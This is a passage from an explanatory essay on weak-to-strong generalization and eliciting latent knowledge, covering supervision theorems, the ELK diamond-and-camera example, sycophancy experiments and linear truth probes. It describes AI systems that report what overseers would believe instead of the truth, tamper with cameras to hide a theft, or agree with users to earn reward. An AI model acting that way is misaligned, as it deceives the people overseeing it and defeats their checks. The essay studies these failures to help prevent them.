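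Suppose the truth lies in this set and the set is *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set is convex if finetuning changes only a final linear layer. In the triangle formed by student, supervisor and truth, the angle at the student is then at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step from the student straight toward the truth would stay inside the set and bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already the point in the set nearest to the supervisor.

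In a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Here that side runs from the supervisor to the truth, so the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor.

In a two-dimensional example of this filtering, the truth is at (0, 0) and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. A supervisor at (3, 4) has a squared error of 25. The student moves to the point nearest the supervisor that it can reach, (3, 0), so its squared error is 9 and its squared disagreement with the supervisor is 16. It has copied the horizontal part of the supervisor's error and dropped the vertical part. If the supervisor is instead at (5, 0), where its squared error is also 25, the student copies the whole error and does no better than the supervisor.

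More recent work finds the same division in richer settings. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes linear regression and shows that the student inherits the teacher's error one-to-one within the part of the problem it has learned and suppresses error outside it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing between supervisors. In its main example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, but one leaves the student with twice the error of the other. The difference depends only on whether the supervisors' largest mistakes lie in a direction that the student can represent.

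Charikar and colleagues tested their bound on small synthetic networks and on a model pretrained on molecules. In both, the gain was close to the disagreement. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the supervisor with the lowest difference between its error and the disagreement, out of eight, also produced the best student. For that student, the difference was about 0.90 but the actual error was about 1.07, which exceeds the simple bound. The theorem's conditions evidently didn't hold exactly. A second version adds error terms for limited data and for cases where the student can only approximate the truth.

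The theorem infers improvement from disagreement only by assuming that the student can represent the target, which is a mild form of the salience account's claim. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better internal representation, disagreement matched the student's loss of accuracy rather than a gain. The same reversal occurred without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because an eight-layer student then learned a worse representation than its two-layer supervisor. A student may therefore fail to copy its supervisor because it is filtering out mistakes or because it is failing to learn the task.

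Later theorems relax these conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to classification with cross-entropy, the loss that Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks. When the student's reachable set isn't convex, they consider mixtures of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) doesn't assume that the set is convex or that the student can reach the target. Its bound has a leftover term, and the student is guaranteed to improve only when that term is small enough.

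### Students that fit every label and still improve

"Cannot copy the errors" suggests that the student fails to fit its training labels. But large networks can often fit any labels, including random ones, so it matters whether the gain remains when the student fits its labels perfectly.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that it can. Their theory treats finetuning as learning a linear function of features fixed in pretraining, and it separates each model's main features, which behave the same way on new examples, from the rest. They derive the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling model:

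gap ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

Here y is the list of correct labels for n examples. P_w keeps the part of the list that the weak model can learn from its main features, so (I − P_w) y is the part it misses. P_s keeps the part of that remainder that the strong model can learn from its own main features. The student therefore falls short of its ceiling exactly on the part of the labels that the strong model could have learned but the weak model couldn't.

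They give a numerical example. The true label y varies around zero with an average square of 1. The weak model's features mix y with unrelated noise ζ of the same size, and its best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ. This leaves out 0.4y and adds 0.49ζ, so the mean squared error is 0.4² + 0.49² ≈ 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The strong model's main feature is y itself, and it also has a very large number of features that are pure noise.

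When the strong model is trained on the weak predictions, it also reproduces the 0.49ζ term, using its noise features, and so fits the training labels almost perfectly. On new examples those features contribute almost nothing, so the model predicts about 0.6y, with an error of 0.16. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. The error matches the disagreement bound, 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, provided that disagreement is measured on new examples, since it is close to zero on the training examples.

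The student still inherits one mistake from the weak model, which is to make predictions that are too small on average. Although this example assumes that the student can represent the target y exactly, the student copies whatever part of the weak model's error is aligned with y.

An advantage of this theory is that researchers can measure, without any correct labels, the overlap between what the supervisor misses and what the student can learn. Xue and colleagues used 150 small transformers as supervisors on molecular tasks, then 22 text-embedding models and 28 language models on language tasks, each time with one fixed strong model. The overlap correlated strongly with the student's error, even with the 28 language models, where they finetuned the whole strong model. This is close to the advance prediction that the salience account lacks, although on almost any theory a better supervisor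 should lead to a lower student error. The overlap also compares the two models rather than measuring how well the strong model represents the task.

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove a more extreme result. In their setting, the student can represent its supervisor's classifier exactly, and the supervisor's labels are barely better than coin flips. The student's accuracy still approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels, though with too few it is also near chance. In some cases, the same strong model fails completely when trained on the small set of correct labels that the supervisor learned from.

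Many classifiers can fit the weak labels perfectly, and the mechanism depends on which one training selects. Wu and Sahai assume that it selects the linear classifier with the smallest weights. A feature that varies a lot needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so training favors such features. The weak labels contain a faint signal of the truth along one of them, while the errors are spread thinly over a huge number of minor features and mostly cancel on new examples. More labels make this signal clearer, whereas in the Bayesian reading of salience they eventually favor the supervisor.

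The proof assumes that the true distinction lies along a feature that the student favors strongly, and more than the supervisor does. Wu and Sahai therefore explain how a student could outperform a supervisor it is fully able to copy, but their explanation assumes something very like salience.

### Gains without pretraining, and pretraining without a gain

Other theorists have derived a gain for students with no pretrained knowledge. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student's only advantage is a wider network. For one family of targets, they find that the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. Other targets and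 stopping times produce a smaller gain or none.

These networks had no pretraining, so weak-to-strong generalization doesn't always require it. The target must still be easier to learn than the errors, and here the network's design and the length of training make it so. Pretraining may still account for much of the gain in GPT-4.

Awano and Suzuki instead assume that pretraining has narrowed the search for the target without identifying it. In their simulation, a model's features are directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and the strong model starts with the target direction confined to a particular 128 of them. It then has to learn that direction from the weak labels. This is harder than choosing between finished concepts, but much easier than searching the whole space.

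Most of the student's favorably placed neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect, within 10,000 training steps. Ordinary finetuning on the true task signal hadn't converged after 20 million steps. But the weak-to-strong student trained mainly on inputs from the relevant 128 dimensions, while the other model's inputs came from the whole space, so the comparison doesn't mean that weak labels are better than correct ones.

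Awano and Suzuki's theorem also doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its teacher on the target task, because the smallest alignment error it guarantees is no lower than the weak model's own. By "surpassing" the weak model, they mean that the student learns the target while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialized weak model never had. Their result supports the idea that weak labels can draw out something partly learned in pretraining, but it doesn't explain why a student would make fewer mistakes than its teacher.

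### How far the two accounts compete

Each account depends on part of the other. Averaging out random mistakes works only if the student can group questions in a way that matches the truth. In the opening example, the 100 questions had to look alike to the student. If half of them had looked like questions whose answer is no, averaging would have produced the wrong answers. The salience account works only if the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than the target. The right answer was equally available to the linear classifiers in every version of the experiment, but they still copied their supervisors when the mistakes were easy to predict.

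The target's salience is therefore best understood relative to the supervisor's particular errors. Tests based on prompting, few-label learning or linear readability don't account for those errors, which could be why they don't reliably predict PGR. Chess may be an example, since a larger model can be better both at finding good moves and at predicting what a weaker player would choose. Burns and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

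The accounts suggest different ways to improve results. If the target is too hard to learn, more exposure to relevant text should help, as it did in reward modeling. A supervisor whose mistakes differ from the student's own should help if the problem is that the errors are too easy to learn. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers some evidence for the second approach. Across pairs of models, the gain was smaller when the supervisor was more similar to the student before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation arises because similar models tend to be close in accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

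Dissimilar supervisors may also help because they know some things the student doesn't, so their labels teach it something as well as indicating the task. Neither account includes this. The same study found that drawing out the student's existing knowledge was important, but that complementary knowledge from the supervisor also contributed significantly. It concludes that the usual strong ceiling is too low, because a student that combined both models' knowledge could exceed it.

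Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the supervisor will generalize worse under plain finetuning. If that is right, success with one supervisor doesn't guarantee success with another. A student could outperform a small language model supervising it on some task but only match a human supervisor on the same task, even if it represents the correct answer equally well in both cases.

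## The case that human judgement will be the more salient concept

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it gets a lot of practice at predicting people, including their common mistakes. If human supervisors then label its training data, their mistakes may be among the easiest for it to learn, and it may imitate the supervisors instead of surpassing them.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu made this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), two years before the OpenAI experiments. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, is about how to train a model to report what it knows when the people training it can't check its answers. This problem is now usually called ELK, after the report's title.

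### The diamond and the camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many anti-theft devices that are too complicated for people to operate. The system contains a *predictor*, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

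Some of those actions could be disastrous in ways the camera doesn't show. A plan might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, or rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens in the room. But the predictor can only predict the video correctly if it accounts for the fake or the tampering, so that information must be somewhere in its computation.

The obvious remedy is for developers to give the predictor a second output, called a *reporter*, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure what happened, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault and makes only clumsy attempts at tampering. They would then hope for *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which the reporter also answers correctly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

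At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* infers what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the predicted video. If a thief walks out with the diamond in plain view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief rigs the camera first, the direct translator still answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. The training data can't include correctly labeled cases like the second, because people would label them wrongly too.

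### Why training might favor the human simulator

Suppose people label 10,000 training questions and get 50 wrong. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000. Training that rewards agreement with the labels therefore scores the simulator higher, and each further human mistake it can predict widens the gap.

Christiano and colleagues think researchers have promising ways to deal with labeling errors. They worry more about the case where people make no errors. The two reporters then give identical answers throughout training, so the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn.

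When the predictor is small, direct translation is probably simpler than human simulation. The translator needs only a way to find each human concept inside the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about what they see. But translation might become more complicated as the predictor grows, while people don't. If the predictor works in terms of atoms or physical fields, the translator has to build up from those to molecules and then solid objects before it can count the people in a room.

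They make this argument more precise using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The imagined people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. The predictor tracks every cell. To find an object, the direct translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern, while the rules people use to predict how objects behave grow more slowly. Once the objects contain enough cells, simulating the people can be simpler than translating for them.

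Penalizing slow reporters might help, since the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. However, what people will believe is sometimes predictable before the truth is. For example, a thief might rig the camera perfectly but steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, although whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter penalized for slowness could then report what people will believe without working out what happens to the diamond.

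Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. A human operator exploits flaw 9 and then labels the result as tampering. Someone watching thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera works. The operator's labels would penalize a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates a more diligent observer who checks all 100 flaws. That second reporter would still fail if the AI's plan relied on physics that nobody understands. Supervisors who know more therefore rule out imitating a less informed human, but a model can still fit their labels by imitating a better informed one.

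Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for bad cases because they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons. A single plausible failure is enough for them to reject a proposal. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but they do not estimate how often it would. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting their standard exists.

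### Small models are harder to imitate than people

The same ambiguity exists for an ordinary chatbot. Training a language model on only correct answers does not favour telling the truth over telling questioners what they think is true, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains.

Language models may also have a shortcut to imitating a human supervisor. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor needs a good model of human behavior anyway, and that a reporter trained together with it would almost inevitably reuse that model. They set this possibility aside because preventing the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, since the reporter could still learn to simulate people on its own. But the shortcut matters a great deal for a model pretrained on human text, because it has already learned much of what it needs to imitate the supervisor before it sees any labels.

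OpenAI's student models had no such head start in predicting a small language model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this difference *imitation saliency* and warn that it "may inflate generalization performance today". Because of this difference, their finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes may not extend to human supervisors. Larger students might copy more human mistakes, because larger models usually predict human text better.

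They tested an extreme version of this worry by making the supervisor trivially easy to imitate. They added either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" to every prompt, depending on the weak model's answer. A student could then match its training labels just by reading the word "correct" or "incorrect".

Almost all of the gain disappeared. With plain finetuning, the average PGR across tasks was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 for the same tasks without the added sentences. With the confidence loss, which rewards the student for being sure of its own answers, it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8. The spread is larger than the average because the confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks. It may have failed on most of the others because the student was already repeating the supervisor's answers by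 the time the loss had much influence, so the loss reinforced those answers.

The added sentences presumably left the student's knowledge of science and sentiment intact, but training no longer brought it out. This is strong evidence that a gain can depend on how hard the supervisor is to imitate.

This experiment is weaker evidence about human supervisors, because they won't put their answers in the prompt, so a model imitating them has to predict their answers from the questions. Some human errors, such as a tired annotator's slips, will be nearly as unpredictable as coin flips. A misconception that millions of people have written down should be much easier to predict. Human supervision probably lies somewhere between OpenAI's ordinary experiments and this extreme one, though where may vary by task.

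Burns and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. The children would make human errors, and researchers could still score the models on questions with known answers. If the strong models outperformed the children by about as much as they outperform small supervisor models, imitation saliency would be less worrying.

### Knowing what supervisors mean and acting on it

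This argument agrees with much of the salience account. The human simulator understands the word "diamond". Christiano and colleagues count a case as a failure only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. They suggest that a model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the terms mean. The model needs that same ability to simulate people.

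Two claims therefore need separate evidence: that the model represents what its supervisors mean, and that training on their labels makes this representation control the model's output. Wentworth, for example, estimated that a simple representation of human values was far more likely than an aligned system.

Optimists often support the second claim with evidence for the first. Garriga-Alonso may well be right that pretrained models understand human values, but a model with that understanding is also good at predicting what people would approve of. The understanding makes it easier to learn either to act on those values or to do what people would approve of, but it doesn't determine which the model will learn. Good results from prompting have the same limitation, because student models mostly repeated their supervisor's answer when it was in the prompt, regardless of their own knowledge.

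Supervisors who label an answer "correct" normally mean that it is true, and they would change the label if someone showed them their mistake. A human simulator may represent this intent perfectly well, since predicting what people will say requires representing what they mean, but it outputs the answer they would have given before anyone corrected them.

### What the impossibility result rules out

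Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into theorems. They describe the world as a network of causally connected variables, including the true answer to a question, an evaluator's verdict and the AI's answer. The AI is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer the evaluator considers true. The human simulator is one example, but the evaluator could also be another program.

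Their first theorem concerns *learnable mistakes*, which are cases where the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given everything the AI can observe. Suppose a programmer checking code sometimes overlooks a certain kind of bug, and the AI can't tell when she will. If she overlooks it 30% of the time, her most likely verdict on code with that bug is still that it is incorrect, so honesty earns the most reward. If she overlooks it 70% of the time, an honest AI matches her verdict on only 30% of these programs, while an AI that calls them correct matches it on 70%. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training data contains learnable mistakes, every AI with the best possible training score is an evaluation simulator.

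OpenAI's students are not counterexamples, because they didn't achieve the best possible score on their weak labels.

The second theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situations outside it. Rewarding true answers and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then lead to the same best behavior in training, so an AI pursuing either goal can do equally well there. If the training method is *indifferent* between AIs that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

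Friedl and colleagues say "may" and give no probability. They rule out only a guarantee of honesty from feedback on the AI's answers alone. Indifference is also a demanding condition, since it requires that, for all the developers know, their method could produce either AI. On the salience account, this condition fails because pretraining has already made the truthful outcome more likely. The theorem can't refute that claim, but it shows that anyone who expects honest answers from correct feedback needs some reason, apart from the feedback itself, to think that training favors honesty.

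The proofs assume, for simplicity, that the AIs behave optimally on all the training data and answer with a single value instead of a probability. The first theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the AI's reward. Finally, the proofs assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This removes the translation problem that made the diamond example so hard. Evaluation simulators can therefore arise even when the AI has no alien concepts.

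These conditions also suggest possible solutions. If the AI can't predict the mistakes, honesty may be its best strategy. A training method might favor honest AIs over equally successful simulators. Developers could base feedback on what they find inside the model as well as on its answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on this last approach but don't propose a solution.

### Limited data, early stopping and consistency checks

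Optimists first point out that real training uses limited data and stops well short of the optimum. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) describes the hope that human feedback comes so close to what people want that the simplest way to fit it is to do what they want. Networks trained in small steps tend to learn simpler patterns first. If the intended concept is simple for a pretrained model and the supervisor's mistakes are complicated, a model stopped early should learn the concept without most of the mistakes. Early stopping did help on OpenAI's language datasets.

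The reply fails when the mistakes are simple too. Harris and colleagues give the example of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user. If raters reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a very short rule that fits many labels. A model could learn it as early as the intended concept, so stopping training early would not remove it. According to the diamond argument, honest reporting may also be the more complicated option for a very large predictor, in which case a preference for simplicity would work against it.

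How many mistakes are tolerable also depends on how much data training needs. If training favors the honest reporter when the labels are perfect, it should still do so when there are very few errors. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would clearly be acceptable, since the training set would then probably contain no mistakes. OpenAI's students tolerated far higher error rates. The strict standard makes sense for mistakes that the model can predict perfectly, since each of those favors the simulator, but it is much too strict for mistakes that look random.

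Christiano and colleagues list several ways to get closer to that standard:

- Penalize an answer only if people are confident that another answer is better, so that the arbitrary details of human answers don't favor a simulator.
- Train a second model to point out how a human label might be wrong, and leave out cases where people become unsure.
- Find the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves in confusing situations, then relabel or discard them.

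Consistency checks compare a model's answers across related situations. Two cases might have nearly identical actions and videos, with signs of tampering visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it is probably a human simulator. But a reporter could also learn to give answers that are consistent in every way people can check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, but it might take so much computation that answering honestly would be easier. They consider this question open.

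The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a contest for ideas about the problem, describes a related proposal. It compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a hacked camera hides the theft. The predicted videos are identical, so a human simulator has to give the same answers for both. Training would reward reporters whose answers differ between the two worlds. This reward alone can't ensure that the answers depend on what happened to the diamond, because a reporter could base them on some other difference between the worlds.

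In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train several reporters with different data and penalties, then treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that only simulates people is unlikely to report tampering that a person wouldn't have. With several reporters, only one has to detect each problem, but the precaution fails if they all learn to imitate humans in the same way.

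### Telling the model how good the supervision was

Harris and colleagues, writing in August 2026, accept that some supervision will be bad. They propose that each training prompt describe the evaluator whose feedback the model is about to receive. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any the model has encountered. Ideally, the model will have connected the flaws in the feedback with the descriptions of flawed evaluators, and will drop those flaws when the description changes.

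They tried this with two biases common among human supervisors, although they generated the feedback artificially. In the first experiment, they finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political writing with four kinds of slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained some copies with correct labels for the slant, some with randomly shuffled labels, and some with no labels. An automated judge then compared the models' responses to 1,350 pairs of new prompts written from opposite political perspectives.

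With no labels in training, the model was even-handed on 49.8% of pairs. With shuffled labels the figure was 49.4%, so extra text alone made no difference. With correct labels in training and the new label "UNBIASED" in the test, the figure rose to 64.8%. A copy not trained on the slanted writing scored 82.0%, so the method recovered a little less than half of the even-handedness lost through the biased training. The judge and the model that wrote the training articles were both Claude models, which may have influenced the scores, and the researchers describe the results as directional.

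The drop from 82.0% to 49.8% mainly reflects a change in when the model acted on its idea of even-handed writing. The original model could write even-handedly, and finetuning is unlikely to have erased that idea, since the word "unbiased" later brought back part of the behavior.

The second experiment tested sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, was given a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting one earned a reward equal to the evaluator's "suggestibility", which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. Models trained with correct labels had this number in their prompts. In the test, the label set suggestibility to zero.

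Without labels, the model wrongly accepted the user's answer 47.9% of the time and was 51.5% accurate, about the same as before training. With correct labels, wrong acceptances fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose to 73.8%. These figures are averages across nine training runs. Six runs learned to follow the label and three stayed sycophantic, so the standard deviation for wrong acceptances was 15.8 points.

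The researchers present both experiments as a proof of concept, and the second leaves out much of the difficulty. Whenever suggestibility was below 1, the truthful answer earned more reward than the sycophantic one, so the model had direct practice at being truthful for less suggestible evaluators. In the test, it only had to continue that pattern from 0.5 down to 0. The researchers also knew the right answer to every sum and exactly how flawed each reward was. Human supervisors of a more capable model would have to describe their own reliability without knowing which of their labels were wrong. A model that predicts people well could then interpret "a perfectly reliable evaluator" as one that people would consider perfectly reliable.

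## What linear probes show about the intended concept

It isn't always possible to tell from a model's answers whether it lacks a concept or has it but answers by some other rule. Researchers therefore also look for the concept in the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, usually with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Probes can often tell true statements from false ones, sometimes even when the model gives wrong answers. This supports the first half of the salience account, that the concept is already there, but recent tests have found many situations in which a probe for truth stops working.

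### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. To probe for truth, researchers run a model, without changing it, on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at one layer. They usually use the activations for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.

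They then train a classifier on the recorded numbers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this standard form:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, and μ is the average of these lists over the training statements. The probe multiplies each entry of h − μ by the matching weight in the list w and adds up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights in w. Since w has one entry per activation, it can be pictured as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a statement lies along this direction, the higher the probe's probability that it is true. Researchers call this a *truth direction*. A simpler way to find one is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones.

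Researchers test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on. They measure either accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gives 0.

A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information. The model may still not use that information when it answers. Finetuning might also teach the model to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes instead of applying the concept, since both may be equally easy to read from the activations.

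A probe can also do well just because true and false statements in a dataset differ in wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this with classifiers given only the words, with no access to a model. On most of the truth datasets it examined, these classifiers did little better than guessing, so wording can't explain most of the published successes within a dataset.

### Probing before and after weak-to-strong training

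Burns and colleagues used probes to measure how salient their tasks were to the strong model. They reasoned that if a probe could recover nearly the best solution to a task, researchers could look for the right probe weights instead of searching through all the ways finetuning can change a model.

On a subset of the language datasets, linear probes trained with ground-truth labels on the model before any finetuning averaged 72% accuracy. Finetuning the whole model on ground-truth labels gave 82%. A probe trained with ground-truth labels on a model already finetuned on weak labels reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between the original probes and full finetuning.

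The first probe's 72% accuracy suggests that the intended concepts were not fully salient beforehand, at least in the sense of being linearly readable. If the model had already held each concept in finished form and the labels only had to identify it, the accuracy should have been closer to 82%. The later 78% suggests that weak labels made the concepts more salient, even though many of those labels were wrong. Training seems to have developed concepts that were partly there, which is closer to Awano and Suzuki's theory than to the idea that the model chooses between ready-made concepts.

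The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of students trained by ordinary finetuning on weak labels. Their activations therefore held more information about the right answers than their outputs did. Burns and colleagues connect this to earlier work on misleading cues, in which finetuning on biased data produced very biased outputs but surprisingly good linear representations of the intended concept. They suggest first finetuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extracting it with a probe. The probe still needs labels, though, and theirs used ground truth, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

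The result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the team probed only the final activations, which the model converts directly into next-token predictions. A pretrained model could represent correctness well in a middle layer but retain less of that information at the end, where only what helps predict the next token is useful. Finetuning might then have carried existing information through to the final activations. Second, the comparison included no model finetuned on an unrelated task, so some of the six points may come from practice with yes-or-no questions in general.

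### Using probes to correct weak labels

If the truth stands out in a strong model's activations, a probe trained on weak labels might learn the truth without learning the supervisor's mistakes. EleutherAI tried this with Llama 3 8B as the student, using activations from layer 16 of 32. One probe was a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The other predicted from the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Each probe had a setting that made it rely more on the dominant patterns in the activations and less on individual labels.

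EleutherAI used these probes in three ways:

- It took the probe's predictions as the final answers.
- It removed the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, then trained the student on the rest.
- It replaced the weak labels with the probe's predictions and trained the student on those.

All three did poorly compared with plain weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets. Averaging over more than 50 neighbors made performance steadily worse on most datasets. Middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones, but no combination of layer and settings was clearly better than the original choice.

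This is evidence against a strong version of the salience account, in which the truth is the dominant pattern in the activations. If it were, a probe that follows dominant patterns should have corrected many of the labels. The supervisor's mistakes may also have been linearly readable, as they were in OpenAI's experiment with linear classifiers, where the students copied their supervisors' errors. But the failure may be specific to probes fitted to weak labels. The Claude agents' method that scored 0.93 also relied on a direction in the student's activations, but it found that direction before using any labels.

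### Is there one direction for truth?

The probes so far were trained separately for each task. A stronger claim is that a model has a single representation of truth that covers many topics. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this on three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used short statements that were uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Each dataset had one sentence pattern and one topic, such as cities, translations of Spanish words or comparisons of numbers. Several datasets also had versions with "not" added.

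The negated versions help separate truth from plausibility. For statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the largest model gave the statement. For the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, using sentences that stated no facts. On some of the truth datasets these probes did worse than guessing, so the models must represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

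Probes for truth often transferred between topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. But the comparisons had to include both "larger than" and "smaller than". In the published results that *How High Is 0.6?* reexamined, a probe based on average differences and trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified about 7% of the "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the largest one. A classifier that saw only the wording got none of them right.

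Scores far below 50% mean that a probe has learned something whose relation to truth reverses when the sentence is negated. Suppose activations have two parts. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 3 if the sentence names two things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and −3 if it doesn't. For ordinary statements without negation, the two parts always have the same sign, so true statements are at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). Subtracting the false average from the true average gives the probe weights of (2, 6).

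The true negated statement "Paris is not in Australia" has activations (1, −3) and scores 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16, so the probe classifies it as false. The false statement "Paris is not in France" has activations (−1, 3) and scores 16, so the probe classifies it as true. If the training set contains equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, the association part averages out, so true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0). The weights are then (2, 0), and the probe classifies both ordinary and negated statements correctly.

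The example also shows how a model can hold a concept while training picks up a different one. Marks and Tegmark call a feature salient when activations vary a lot along its direction. Here the association feature is three times as large as the truth feature, so training picks up association until the data separates the two.

### Does the model use the direction?

To test this, Marks and Tegmark changed a model's activations while it was judging whether statements were true. They first located the relevant information by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. The activations over the end of the statement, including the final period, had a large effect on the model's verdict. They then added a truth direction to those activations to make false statements look true, or subtracted it to make true statements look false.

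Each change's score measures how far it moved the model's verdicts. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The direction came from statements about cities and their negations, and was tested on statements about Spanish translations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference between averages scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A later reproduction, *MURANO* (2026), got 0.88 and 0.98.

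A direction that logistic regression found in the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. So accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model relies on the direction a probe finds. The causal test isn't decisive either, because the direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 despite being unreliable at detecting truth. This may be because likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95 in the translations.

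Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't use such simple statements to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", which is a more basic problem with treating this as evidence about the intended concept. Nearly everyone who has heard of Denver knows that it isn't in Vietnam, so a direct translator and a human simulator would give the same answer, and the probe could have found the representation that either one uses.

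*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why pretraining would produce a truth direction. In text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that tracks which kind it is reading can better predict what follows. In the paper's small artificial setting, networks first memorized facts and only much later learned to separate true from false statements linearly. A feature learned for this purpose might reflect what sort of text the model is reading as well as whether a particular sentence is true.

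### Models trained to give wrong answers

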